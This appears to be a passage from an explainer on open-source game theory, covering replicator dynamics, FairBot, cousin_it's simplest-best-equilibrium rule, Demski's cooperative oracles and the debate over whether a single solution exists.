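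Duclaux and colleagues study *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary theory in which programs that earn more than average become more common. This kind of selection doesn't require the programs to reason. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, it led to more cooperation when programs had more information about each other. They varied this information, from none to the full source code, by giving each program a probability distribution over what the other might be.

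To see why the process can favour cooperation, suppose that a share x of a population plays FairBot and everyone else always defects. With the payoffs from earlier, FairBot gets 2 against itself and 1 against a defector, for an average of 1 + x. A defector always gets 1. FairBot therefore spreads from any positive share, even though universal defection is also an equilibrium.

Evolution has a different result in the 4/5 game. Suppose a share x of the population always plays D and the rest always play C. Pairing is random, and nothing distinguishes player 1 from player 2. D players do better than C players when x is below 5/9 and worse when it is above, so the population settles at the mixed equilibrium, where about half the pairs get nothing. If players 1 and 2 come from separate populations, the process can reach (D, C) or (C, D), depending on the starting shares. Evolution can therefore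 replace an equilibrium with a better one without settling which equilibrium is played when two favour different players.

### The simplest best equilibrium

cousin_it's rule, from *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, avoids learning. In a game where all players have the same utility function, each follows the simplest equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility, and keeps to it however their beliefs change during the game. The players needn't have similar programs or prove anything about each other's minds. Once the others follow the plan, nobody has a reason to cheat, because no other plan could give anyone more. cousin_it therefore thought that people could use the rule in real life, unlike versions of updateless decision theory that require detailed proofs about other people's reasoning.

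A reader pointed out that the plan may not be best if the others aren't following it. If everyone else has decided to say "yea", you shouldn't say "nay" just because the ideal plan calls for it. cousin_it agreed that the rule at best justifies assuming that the others will comply, and admitted to wavering about the idea.

The simplicity condition also assumes that the agents agree on which option is simpler. In Dai's original game, AB and BA are equally good, and which is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. Copies share a language, but strangers need some reason to expect their languages to rank the two the same way, so for them the rule works like a focal point.

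cousin_it suggested relaxing the limit to a shared utility function for groups that can jointly secure the highest expected utility for all their members. This would cover the stag hunt, but still not the prisoner's dilemma or the 4/5 game, where no outcome gives both players their highest payoff. cousin_it found it a little worrying to leave out even the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, but also saw this as a sign that the rule stops in the right place. Cooperation there requires protection against cheating, which takes detailed knowledge of the other player.

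### Cooperative oracles

Demski suggested going further with *cooperative oracles*, which build on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by randomising some of its answers. If each agent maximises expected utility given the oracle's answers, the agents play a Nash equilibrium. They treat each other as part of the world, as Demski wanted, and need no separate rule for reasoning about other players.

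An ordinary reflective oracle may lead the players to a bad equilibrium. A cooperative oracle is meant to give answers that lead them to one that is close to Pareto-optimal among the Nash equilibria. In the high/low game, both players would then choose high. For players with the same utility function, a cooperative oracle serves the same purpose as UDT1.1's joint plan, and it also applies when their utility functions differ.

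Requiring the oracle to select a Pareto-optimal equilibrium doesn't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In the 4/5 game, this requirement rules out the mixed equilibrium, but (C, D) and (D, C) are both Pareto-optimal, so some further feature of the oracle has to determine which is selected. The players will coordinate in either case because they consult the same oracle, but player 1 would prefer one that selects (D, C). Agents with different origins would also need a reason to rely on the same oracle.

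cousin_it had been excited by reflective oracles at first, but lost interest on realising that they could do better than mutual defection only if the oracle had "a will of its own" that pulled the players towards good outcomes. That would impose a solution from above instead of deriving it from what each agent has reason to do. Demski's version is more modest, since the agents do maximise their own expected utility. The objection still applies to the choice among equilibria, which the oracle makes for them.

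### A zoo of solutions?

Several months before Barasz and colleagues published their work on FairBot, cousin_it predicted that it would lead to "a zoo of solutions" instead of a unique best one. Years later, cousin_it thought the prediction had come true and could not imagine what a successful general attack on game theory would look like. Demski also gave significant probability to a zoo of solutions, but said he had recently become more optimistic than usual that a less scattered answer exists.

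Barasz and colleagues provide some support for cousin_it. For any program X, one can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so no program does best against every opponent. They find further obstacles to optimality even among programs that act on proofs about behaviour, though they don't rule out a weaker standard of optimality.

Oesterheld's result gives some support to Demski's optimism, because it shows that four programs built on different principles all cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But mutual cooperation is the obvious target in that game, whereas in the 4/5 game the programs' designers would first have to agree on who gets the 5.
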